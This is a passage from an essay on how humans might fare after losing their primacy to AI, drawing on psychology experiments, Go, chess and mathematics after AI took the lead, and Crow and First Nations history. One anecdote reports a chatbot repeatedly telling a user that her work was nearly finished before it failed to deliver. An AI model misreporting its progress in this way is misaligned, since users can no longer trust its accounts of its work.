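### Faith in a powerful order

Another theory, called compensatory control, predicts that people who lose control will start to like whoever has it. In *God and the Government* (2008), Aaron Kay and colleagues argued that people find it frightening to think that events are random. They can bear having little control as long as they believe that something powerful and orderly is in charge. When they feel they are losing control, they put more faith in God or the state.

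Kay and colleagues asked some participants to remember a good event they had controlled and others to remember one they had not. They used good events so that low mood couldn't explain the result. Participants who remembered an event they hadn't controlled expressed more belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, lowering participants' sense of control made them defend their country's political system more strongly. Conversely, people who read a challenge to the usefulness of such systems overestimated their own control. In survey data from 67 countries, people who felt less in control of their lives wanted governments to take more responsibility, especially where they had reason to think the government meant well.

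The experiment on God has not held up. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay himself, published a repeat of it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They found fairly strong evidence that remembering a lack of control had no effect on belief in a controlling God in either country. Feeling less in control of life in general was associated with stronger belief in such a God among Americans but not among the Dutch. In the same year, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported that experimental threats to people's control did not make them see patterns in random images, which psychologists had thought was another way people compensate for a loss of control.

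The hypothesis may be false, or remembering one event for a few minutes may do almost nothing to an adult's sense of control, in which case the experiments didn't test the hypothesis properly. The American correlation fits the second explanation, but it could also exist because poor people in the United States tend both to have less control over their lives and to be more religious.

If the hypothesis were true, AI rule would partly create its own support. As the systems took over more decisions, people would feel less in control and so would put more faith in the systems, provided the systems seemed powerful, orderly and kind. The Burgundian farmer's trust in God may have worked like this. Oddly, the hypothesis also implies that the teacher, who still runs her own life, should trust the AI systems less than someone they allow to decide nothing, because she has less need of an outside power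 to believe in. A government that wanted a loyal population would therefore have a reason to leave people as little personal control as possible.

By the same reasoning, an obvious failure by the systems could make people overestimate what they could do without them. But given the failed replications, we shouldn't count on people becoming fond of AI rule in this way, or dismiss their approval in advance as a mere symptom.

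### Majorities that expect to lose their majority

Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson studied white Americans' worry about their group's rank in *On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America* (2014). The Census Bureau had projected that racial minorities would make up more than half the country's population by 2042. In the first of four experiments, some white Americans without a party affiliation answered a question mentioning that minorities already outnumbered whites in California. They leaned more towards the Republican Party than those who answered a different question about population. In the other three, white Americans who read about the national projection gave more conservative answers on policy than those who read about something else, whichever party they supported. Their answers were more conservative even on policies that had no obvious connection to race.

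In one version of the experiment, participants also read that white Americans would probably keep their position in society despite the change in numbers. These participants shifted less. People seem to have been bothered by the prospect of falling in rank, with the numbers mattering mainly as a sign of it.

Later studies found that the reaction varies a great deal. Dowell Myers and Morris Levy (2018) gave some white Americans the usual story that white people will become a minority, and gave others an equally accurate one in which intermarriage and changing ideas of who counts as white would preserve a white majority. Among Republicans, 74 percent felt angry or anxious after the first story and 29 percent after the second. In 2022, Richeson and two other colleagues reported that white Americans' reactions depended on their political ideology, so the original finding that party made no difference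 may have been too simple.

Diana Mutz looked for the same kind of threat in a real election. *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) used a survey of about 1,200 Americans who were questioned in both 2012 and 2016. People whose own finances had got worse were no more likely than others to move towards Donald Trump. People who had come to prefer a society in which some groups dominate others were more likely to, as were people whose views on trade and China had moved closer to his. Mutz concluded that these voters feared for the standing of dominant groups at home and of the United States in the world.

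The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed the same data and disagreed. He argued in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) that views on trade and China reflect worries about jobs at least as much as worries about rank. A steelworker who opposes imports from China may be worried about America's place in the world or about his own job. Mutz published a reply, but the two did not reach agreement. Morgan seems right that her questions can't separate the two motives, but this isn't evidence that status was unimportant. The same difficulty would arise if voters turned against AI, since most of them would also fear for their jobs.

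Craig and Richeson's experiments give better evidence that a threat to a group's rank can change people's politics, even when they lose nothing personally. A candidate in the teacher's country who promised to put humans back in charge might therefore win votes from people whose lives were going well. But the white Americans in these experiments were thinking about losing rank to fellow citizens, towards whom some already felt hostile, in a country with a long history of racial conflict, and humans have no such history with AI. The experiments also measured political opinions rather than happiness, so they are relevant to whether people would accept the loss but provide very little evidence about whether they could endure it.

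### People who read about machines

In the studies that come closest to testing the loss of primacy, participants hear about AI systems or robots and then answer questions. In *Can We Control It?*, Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck (2017) showed people a video of robots. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that they were not. Viewers who believed the robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to people's safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more inclined to favor halting research on robots.

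This suggests that people care about more than their jobs. But a robot that ignores commands might also run someone over, and viewers who feared it for that reason could easily have agreed that it threatened human uniqueness too.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tried a gentler approach in *The AI Effect* (2023). They first found out which traits people think humans share with AI, such as calculation and language use, and which they think are unique to humans, such as a sense of humour, morality and the capacity for love. Participants then read about either advances in AI or an unrelated subject. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human.

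Their reaction resembles that of Daniel Gilbert's rejected professors, who decided they had never much liked the department. It also supports Cambria and colleagues' proposal that people could take pride in empathy once machines are cleverer, since people apparently start doing this after reading a single article. But this might not work indefinitely. AI systems already make jokes, and if people came to believe that AI could also love, they would have to find something else essential to being human. The experiment also shows only that participants changed their ratings, not whether doing so made them feel better.

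In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray examined whether robots might bring people together, as outside threats can. They reported six studies with 3,312 participants in total. People who had been thinking about robot workers showed less prejudice towards other races and religions. They were more willing to accept members of these groups as leaders or relatives, and in an economic simulation they paid workers from different groups more equally. This seemed to be because robots made them more aware of belonging to a single human group.

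For the teacher, this would mean that humanity could lose standing in the world while people gained standing in one another's eyes, which is where most recognition has always come from. But in 2020 Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who worried more about automation also tended to be more hostile to immigrants. Perhaps people feel united when they merely think about robots, but divided when they have to compete for the remaining jobs. The unity also depends on people seeing machines as outsiders, so it might disappear if they came to see AI systems as family, as Robin Hanson recommends.

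The largest recent set of experiments separates autonomy from sentience, two qualities that stories about AI usually combine. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) asked 2,702 American adults to read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In some versions, Corion was autonomous. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, abandoned its assigned calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In other versions, it was sentient and enjoyed the breeze. In the rest, it was both or neither.

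Autonomy made participants see AI as slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. In the first, participants rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average after reading the autonomous version and 12 after reading the other. Yet their ratings of how harmful AI is differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect was even smaller in the last and largest experiment. Reading about an autonomous Corion did not make participants more likely to support a ban on advanced AI. Sentience raised support for a ban in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the last.

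Participants who read about autonomy also thought that AI deserved better treatment. This complicates the idea that humans are simply defending their rank, since people who resent a rival don't usually become more concerned about its rights. This concern may help explain why reading about autonomy didn't increase support for bans, though Pauketat and colleagues suggest instead that one AI's abilities may have little effect on people's views about policy.

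These results differ from those of Złotowski and colleagues, whose autonomous robots did increase support for stopping research. Robots that disregard commands are more alarming than an assistant that reads about the weather, and neither resembles a system that directs the world economy. Pauketat and colleagues point out that their measures combine tangible threats, such as job loss, with intangible ones, such as the loss of human uniqueness. So even if participants had been much more worried, the experiment couldn't have shown that they were worried about humanity's standing.

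### What a short experiment leaves out

Most of the studies of standing lasted less than an hour. Participants read a page or watched a video, answered some questions, and went back to a world that humans still ran. They were reacting to news of a loss, and as with Gilbert's professors, their alarm beforehand is poor evidence of how they would feel ten years after AI had taken over.

Lasting conditions can also have effects that short ones don't, and nobody can tell in advance whether the harm will fade or grow. People get used to many misfortunes but never quite recover from unemployment. If Schulz had ended his study after two months, he would have concluded that a little control was good for elderly people, and he would have missed that they later did worse than those he had left alone.

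Every participant in these experiments also grew up when humans were the main shapers of history. To learn about the teacher, researchers would have to study people who grew up after that had ended. The nearest equivalents are living members of peoples such as Canada's First Nations, who were born long after others took over their government.

These studies are also hard to apply to the loss of human primacy because their subjects could compare themselves with luckier people. Langer and Rodin's second-floor residents could hear that people two floors up were making their own choices, and white Americans who expected to fall in rank knew who would rise. If humanity lost its primacy, there would be no luckier group of humans to envy. On the other hand, a person who loses control of one part of life can usually turn to another, and someone whose group has lost rank can join a different group,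 but nobody could leave humanity.

### Daily users of chatbots

People who use AI every day at least have real experience of living with it, even if their world is far from the teacher's. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, carried out between April and July 2025. The researchers recruited most of the participants as daily chatbot users, and the rest were friends or relatives of those users. Participants made short video diaries and then talked to interviewers for about two hours in their homes or offices. Google funded the study and employed several of its authors.

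Participants most often reported that using AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Charmaine, in Singapore, thought it had taught her to speak better at work, and that as a result her male colleagues respected her more and her employer paid her more. Koh, the father of an autistic boy, had not known what to ask the specialists, and now felt able to judge whether they were any good. The chatbots' mistakes did little to weaken these feelings. Rhonda, who owns a small business in the United States, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her escape from a religious cult.

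The gains were largest among people whose lives were least stable. Angela, an American with several jobs, had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends. She called her chatbot her adviser and her "big sister". Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had felt in control of his life since childhood, used AI often and noticed no difference. This roughly fits the theory of compensatory control, but Angela may simply have had more problems for a chatbot to help with.

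Some participants feared that these gains had a downside. Travis, who used AI to analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, since they recorded people's feelings but did not test their abilities. They also recruited mainly people who used chatbots every day, and anyone who had felt weaker for using one had probably stopped.

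Few participants felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. Koh could deal better with the clinic but had no more say over how clinics work. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, felt powerless over what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. "It's just going to happen." Most of the others were also very sceptical about AI's effects on society but did not plan to use it less.

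## Go, chess and mathematics after machines took the lead

The chatbots in Beacock's study could still fail to finish a presentation on time, but professional Go players have spent years training with machines that none of them expects to beat. Chess players have been in that position since about the turn of the century, and mathematicians may have joined them in 2026. Unlike participants in a short experiment, these people can describe what it is like to keep doing something they no longer lead.

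### What Lee Sedol lost

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became number one again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He had other reasons too. According to Futurism, he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues.

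In later interviews he put more weight on AI. He told Wakabayashi and Young, in *Defeated by A.I., a legend in the board game go warns*, that losing had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". He explained himself most fully in August 2026, in a Korean newspaper interview with 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*. He had always assumed that he would inspire other players by helping to advance the technique of Go and showing them a broad direction. Once he had to understand and follow AI, he could not see what direction he had left to show anyone, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He had also learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers. In a magazine feature quoted by towforce (2026), in *Article*, he said, "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

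When Lee retired, he could still beat nearly every human alive, he was famous, and he was free to keep playing. But he had lost his part in deciding how Go would develop, and for him, private pleasures and other people's admiration did not make up for that. Humanity would suffer a similar loss on a larger scale if it were no longer the main shaper of history.

But few professionals had ever set the direction of Go. A player ranked two-hundredth in 2015 was already studying moves that better players had invented, and after AlphaGo he studied a
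machine's moves as well. Lee was one of those few, so his situation is closer to the cancer researcher's than to the schoolteacher's.

Lee seems to have endured the loss fairly well. He told 연 that being the first to face AlphaGo was an honour and that he would certainly play the match again, but prepare better. Since retiring he has written, lectured, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation. In October 2026 he joined a television variety show as an everyday worker, and The Korea Daily's *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards* (2026) treated his unemployment as a joke. The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) reports that, at a reunion with DeepMind's chief executive in April, he said AI could be a partner for humanity but that "we need to be careful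 not to lose control".

### The professionals who kept playing

Lee retired, but most professionals kept playing and learned from the machines. Competing without them is now practically impossible, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, uses KataGo, a program that recommends moves, every morning. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin, nicknamed "Shintelligence", chooses the same move as AI more than 37 percent of the time.

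*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much professional Go players had improved. The study used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. If those chances were 49 and 52 percent, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The comparisons required 58 billion hypothetical positions.

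Shin and colleagues found that the quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves, which no professional in their records had played in the same situation, also became more common and more closely associated with good play. The researchers suggest that AI may have encouraged players to leave traditional strategies and explore.

The finding about quality is convincing, although every professional got access to the programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The finding about novelty is harder to interpret. A move that is new to human records may have been copied from a program, in which case the player did no exploring. Lee could accept all of the paper's results and still say that players were copying from an answer key.

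The American Go teacher Nate Morse says in an interview with Lantz (2026) that players can copy the new patterns, but that they also learned something more general from AI. They used to follow standard opening sequences to the end, and they learned that they can break off any sequence at any point if another part of the board matters more. A player who has absorbed this will find moves that no program gave him. But players don't always understand what they are learning. Kim, a leading professional, said that AI seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension", according to towforce.

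In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in a three-game match to mark ten years since Lee's defeat. He put two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that he had estimated his chances at around 10 percent, and that the AlphaGo that beat Lee would need about three stones to play KataGo evenly. Shin lost the first game but won the other two, earning 250 million won (about $180,000) and a luxury car.

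The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo said afterwards, "I believe it still has meaning," because it showed that humans could hold their own, even in a small way. He did not claim that he could beat KataGo regularly, even with two stones. Morse adds that the organisers had left some of KataGo's settings for handicap games turned down. Still, Shin apparently thinks it is worth narrowing a gap that he says nobody can close, and Lee did not. Shin was a teenager in 2016 and has spent his best years with AI, whereas Lee was already in his thirties. The adjustment view would predict this difference if the loss is hardest on people who had the lead and remember it. But the difference could also come from temperament, and young players who felt as Lee did may have left Go before becoming known.

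The programs have not helped everyone equally. Lee said in July that the best players had made the best use of AI and pulled further ahead of the rest, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). Shin Jin-seo's prize does not show what ordinary professionals earn. The programs also let players without a strong teacher nearby train at home, which Fanatical Futurist credits with helping more women climb the rankings.

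### Chess since Deep Blue

Chess players have had longer than Go players to get used to machines being better than them. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. If people played chess only to find the best moves, or watched only to see them, the game should have declined.

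Chess has become much more popular. Chess.com, a website that opened ten years after Kasparov's defeat, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. In January 2023 it reported more than ten million active members in a single day, and its servers were overloaded. The New York Times reported that people watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch between March and August 2020, four times as many as in the previous six months.

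These figures are a little inflated, since many members signed up and never returned. They also don't show that machines helped. The internet made it easy to find an opponent, the pandemic kept people at home, and in late 2020 millions of households watched *The Queen's Gambit*, a television drama about a fictional human player. But the figures contradict the prediction that people would lose interest in chess once a machine had mastered it.

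Computer programs also play each other in online tournaments, at a far higher standard than any human game, but only enthusiasts watch them. Spectators seem to want things that strong programs lack. A human champion may be exhausted, afraid of losing his title or eager to humiliate a rival, and he may ruin six hours' work with one move. In Go, Shin Jin-seo said, KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, while humans make bold or unexpected moves to suit the situation. Lee told The Korea Herald that every human move contains "a player's personality and emotions" (*Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, 2026). People in Santoro and Monin's experiment also valued such traits more after reading about AI.

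The programs even make human chess better to watch. A bar beside the board shows the computer's estimate of who is winning, so a beginner can see that the world champion has blundered before the champion knows it. Spectators object only when a player gets the same help, because they value a brilliant move only if a person found it. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating, which Niemann denied. The dispute made headlines around the world.

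### Mathematicians in 2026

Few people would watch someone spend six years proving a theorem, so mathematics cannot survive as a spectator sport. By September 2026, AI had saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to be as hard as professional research. That month, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. The model took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formal checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

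More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded with an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they warned that the rush to solve problems could undermine the subject's purpose. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

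On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

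One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real part had to be less than 1, but could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The manuscript claims that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". An unnamed researcher at Anthropic called the whole release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

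Much of the work was unverified in October. Mathematicians had not confirmed the result about the zeros, a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to some problems), or a claimed answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. A company representative said that about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. The model's developers had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, but someone still has to confirm that each translated statement matches the original problem.

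The Association for Human Mathematics, whose 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

Buckmaster, who has his own quarrel with the company, said the release had wiped out many early-career mathematicians' research programmes. Some of them feared they had contributed to it by discussing their ideas with AI tools, and may now talk less about their work. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University wanted the field to focus more on its community than on raw solutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

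In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper but found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check the proof's many cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

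On Thurston's view, mathematicians might have more to do than ever, because they would have hundreds of new proofs to understand. But this work would consist of following AI, which Lee found meaningless. Some mathematicians will enjoy it, as many people enjoy learning theorems that Euler proved in the eighteenth century, but it is unclear whether governments will pay thousands of them to do it.

### Where the comparison fails

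Two friends can enjoy a game of chess in a park however well computers play. But in mathematics, only one person can be the first to prove a theorem, and universities give doctorates and jobs largely for being first. A student whose problem appears among the 722 manuscripts has lost her chance to be first, and chess players lost nothing like that when Deep Blue won. She can still rediscover the proof for pleasure, which would be an artificial purpose in Bostrom's sense, but that wouldn't get her an academic job.

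The results of mathematics and science also matter to people who take no part in the work. Engineers may use a theorem and patients need a drug, but nobody outside chess is better off because a move was good. Human chess is therefore a poor guide to how long humans could keep a place in science or government. The freight managers' customers didn't care who signed a contract, but chess fans care who made the move, so a tournament that replaced its players with faster, better machines would lose its audience. Competition therefore protects human players, though it works against human managers. Mathematics is probably somewhere in between, since some people who pay for it want understanding and others want answers.

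Humans also still decide what all three pursuits are for. People wrote the rules of Go, and they ban players from using computers during a game. Shin Jin-seo's sponsors plan to make KataGo stronger for next year's match, and people gave OpenAI's model the roughly 4,000 problems. As of October, AI systems were not choosing which problems were worth solving. If they did, mathematicians would lose the part of the work that Lee valued most in Go.

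The mathematicians' anger is weak evidence about how people would react to AI leadership, because much of it is directed at a company over credit, errors and secrecy. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had said that AI companies should not try advanced problems on their internal models, since laboratories could then get ahead of everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject. OpenAI consulted the group and published anyway. It overruled people who had less computing power, which could happen even if humans remained the main shapers of history.

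No one in these fields lost political power either. Lee could leave Go and try television, and chess players who lose to computers can still vote. Mathematicians could sign letters and refuse to cooperate, which had some effect. OpenAI helped set up the advisory group under pressure from them because it still wanted their help and approval. People who had lost primacy to AI systems that needed neither would lack this leverage.

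## Peoples and ruling classes that lost their power

Some peoples have lost far more than Lee Sedol did, and historians can follow them and their descendants for a century or longer. But the Crow of Montana, the First Nations of British Columbia and the Xhosa of southern Africa lost land and lives along with their power, so it is hard to tell which loss caused the harm. Britain's aristocrats, and later Britain itself, lost power but stayed well fed, so they are probably the closest historical parallel to the schoolteacher.

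### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow hunted buffalo on the northern plains and fought the Sioux, the Cheyenne and others for hunting territory. An 1851 treaty recognised about 38 million acres as theirs, and another in 1868 left them about 8 million. By the mid-1880s hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo, and the United States had ended wars between tribes and settled the Crow on a reservation.

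In the late 1920s the Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, but he would not talk about the years after the buffalo disappeared. He said that the hearts of his people fell to the ground then and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher Jonathan Lear started from this remark by Plenty Coups to ask how people should face the possible collapse of their culture. He set aside the obvious explanation, that Plenty Coups was depressed, and asked what it would mean for the remark to be literally true.

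His answer depends on what the Crow meant by a coup. A warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and he then had to hold that line or die. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 2007, explains that this mattered so much because the Crow moved with the herds, so their borders moved too, and they needed a way to make rivals recognise those borders. Children got their names from famous exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed mostly for success in war.

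After the wars ended, a Crow man could no longer plant a coup stick, because pushing a stick into the ground no longer had that meaning. Lear illustrates this kind of loss with restaurants. A customer can still order a buffalo burger after the last buffalo has died, and be disappointed, but in a future without restaurants nothing anyone does would count as ordering. In Lear's view, the Crow had lost the concepts that made an act brave or shameful, and therefore worth telling. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." In 1887 some young Crow men raided another tribe for horses, as their fathers had done. The government's agent treated them as thieves, and their leader died in the resistance that followed, which soldiers and police put down.

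Lear also tries to explain why Plenty Coups did not despair. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that foretold, with little disguise, the end of the Crow way of life. In the dream he was told to be like the chickadee, a small bird that the Crow admired for listening and learning from others. The dream gave him reason to believe that the Crow would survive, but it did not show what a good life would then be. Lear calls this radical hope, meaning hope for something good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand.

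Plenty Coups led the Crow into an alliance with the United States, and then into farming. He urged young people to go to university, saying of the white man, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again". He also led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep much of their land. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader who had beaten General Custer, thought cooperating with the government was dishonourable. Lear declines to say who was right, but Taylor thinks Plenty Coups had the better grasp of reality. Taylor is less sure that people can sustain a hope like Plenty Coups's without faith in something definite, such as God, history or their own resilience.

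Lear's reading depends heavily on a single sentence, and Linderman relied on interpreters and sign language. In Linderman's account, Plenty Coups went on to say that there was little singing anywhere, and that Linderman had seen for himself what happened to the Crow. That sounds more like grief than a remark about concepts. But Lear presents his reading only as something Plenty Coups could have meant. According to Theomag, Lear also visited the Crow and talked with them many times.

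Frederick Hoxie's history of the Crow, *Parading Through History* (1995), is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing happened. It describes the reservation years as a time when the Crow built a political nation, with leaders who argued their case before Congress. The old concepts may not have died. In 1945 a Crow soldier named Joseph Medicine Crow touched a living enemy, took his weapon, led a successful war party and stole horses from a group of SS officers. Crow elders ruled that he had done the four deeds required of a war chief. Lear could reply that the Second World War had briefly brought back the conditions in which such deeds made sense. But the elders could still recognize these deeds sixty years after the last intertribal raids.

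The cancer researcher whose work AI has taken over is in a position like the one Lear describes. She can still run experiments, but if AI has already found every result, nothing she does will count as a discovery. Taylor gives a reason to think that most modern people would cope better than the Crow. If concerts no longer existed, a violinist could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner, whereas a Crow father who could not pass on a warrior's skills hardly knew what being a father involved. But each modern person in Taylor's examples loses only one pursuit, and John Danaher feared that people would lose most of theirs at once.

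Besides their concepts, the Crow lost their main source of food and most of their land. Many of them died of disease, and the government suppressed their ceremonies and put their children in boarding schools. They lost the life they knew how to live, but they had never been the main shapers of history outside their own country. They had been a fairly small people with stronger enemies.

### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

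Canada banned the potlatch, a central ceremony of many First Nations on the west coast, from 1885 to 1951, and sent large numbers of Indigenous children to residential schools. Like the teacher, young people in these communities in the late 1980s had grown up after the loss. If losing power stopped hurting once no one alive remembered having it, they should have been doing fairly well.

In a 1998 study, the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde used coroners' records to count suicides in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. The yearly suicide rate among Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 for all young people in the province.

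The researchers thought that people protect their own lives partly because they feel connected to the person they will become, and that a broken culture makes this connection harder to maintain. They therefore looked for signs that each of 196 communities, known as bands, was rebuilding its culture or regaining control of its affairs. They chose six that they could find in official records: a measure of self-government, early efforts to claim traditional land, control of schools, control of health services, control of police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities.

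Each of these markers was associated with a lower rate of youth suicide. The rate was 18 per 100,000 in communities with self-government and 121 in those without it. It was 71 with control of schools and 116 without, and 99 with cultural buildings and 129 without. Communities with all six markers had no youth suicides, while those with none had a rate of 137.5.

These rates come from small numbers. The self-governing communities had about 2,200 young people, so a rate of 18 means two deaths in five years. At the other communities' rate, about thirteen would have died. That gap would rarely arise by chance if the deaths were independent, but one suicide can lead to more. The psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer thinks this happened in Attawapiskat, an Ontario town where one person in 15 attempted suicide within a few months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Canada's aboriginal suicide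 crisis, lesson on protective power of culture*. A few such clusters could make one group of communities look much more dangerous than another.

The best-known finding from this research is that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides. This is much weaker evidence that some communities had solved the problem than many people assume. There were 97 suicides in all, about one for every two bands. If every band had been the same size and faced the same risk, about 120 would still have had none. The case for self-government therefore depends on the comparisons between communities with and without the markers.

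Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* (2008), reported that the pattern continued from 1993 to 2000. They added two markers, local control of child services and a majority of women on the band council, and communities with all eight markers had no suicides. Poverty did not seem to explain the differences, because a rough index of each community's economic position had a correlation of only 0.11 with its suicide rate. The chapter also says that over 90 percent of the earlier youth suicides occurred in under 10 percent of the bands, which cannot be right if 85 bands had at least one of the 97 deaths.

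The follow-up confirms the pattern, but the same researchers carried it out in the same province. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, knew of nobody who had repeated the work elsewhere, but they found a similar pattern for diabetes. Among 31 Alberta communities, the disease was less common where more people knew their traditional language, even after adjustment for income, unemployment and schooling.

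The nearest independent test for suicide comes from Australia. In *Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people*, Gibson, Stuart and colleagues (2021) studied 127 suicides in Queensland among people aged 10 to 19. The yearly rate was 26 per 100,000 in areas where Indigenous people took little part in cultural and community life, and 14 in areas where they took a greater part. The gap was larger for discrimination, with a rate of 24 where at least a quarter of Indigenous residents reported it and about 9 elsewhere. Knowledge of Indigenous languages made no clear difference. Gibson and colleagues could not test the effect of self-government, because Indigenous communities in Australia have so little of it.

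It is also unclear what the Canadian markers measure. Oster and colleagues point out that they may reflect local autonomy as much as culture, and *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* counts five of the original six as signs of advocacy and empowerment. The distinction matters a great deal for the teacher, who could keep her culture but lose all her power, or the reverse. The data cannot settle the question, because self-government never occurred without other markers. All but two of the self-governing communities had at least five of them.

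The data also don't show which came first. A community with trusted leaders and little addiction is better able to spend ten years suing the government for its land, and its young people would probably be safer with or without the lawsuit. Differences in material conditions may matter too, even if general poverty does not. *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?*, for example, examines communities that have gone for years without safe tap water. Finally, a pattern across communities need not hold for the individuals in them. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* unexpectedly found that young people who valued their cultural identity, according to their parents, were no safer than others.

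The evidence counts against one simple form of the adjustment view, since being born after a loss does not guarantee that people will be all right. More encouragingly, it suggests that people might need only some control over local life. The self-governing bands ran schools, clinics and fire engines, which are not so different from the teacher's swimming pool, but none of them had any say over the direction of Canada, let alone the world.

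### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa fought wars with the Cape Colony over more than seventy years and lost land in most of them. After the war of 1850–53, the British governor, Sir George Grey, began paying the chiefs salaries in place of the fines they had collected as judges, and appointed magistrates to work alongside them. Meanwhile, lungsickness, a disease that arrived with European cattle, was killing Xhosa herds.

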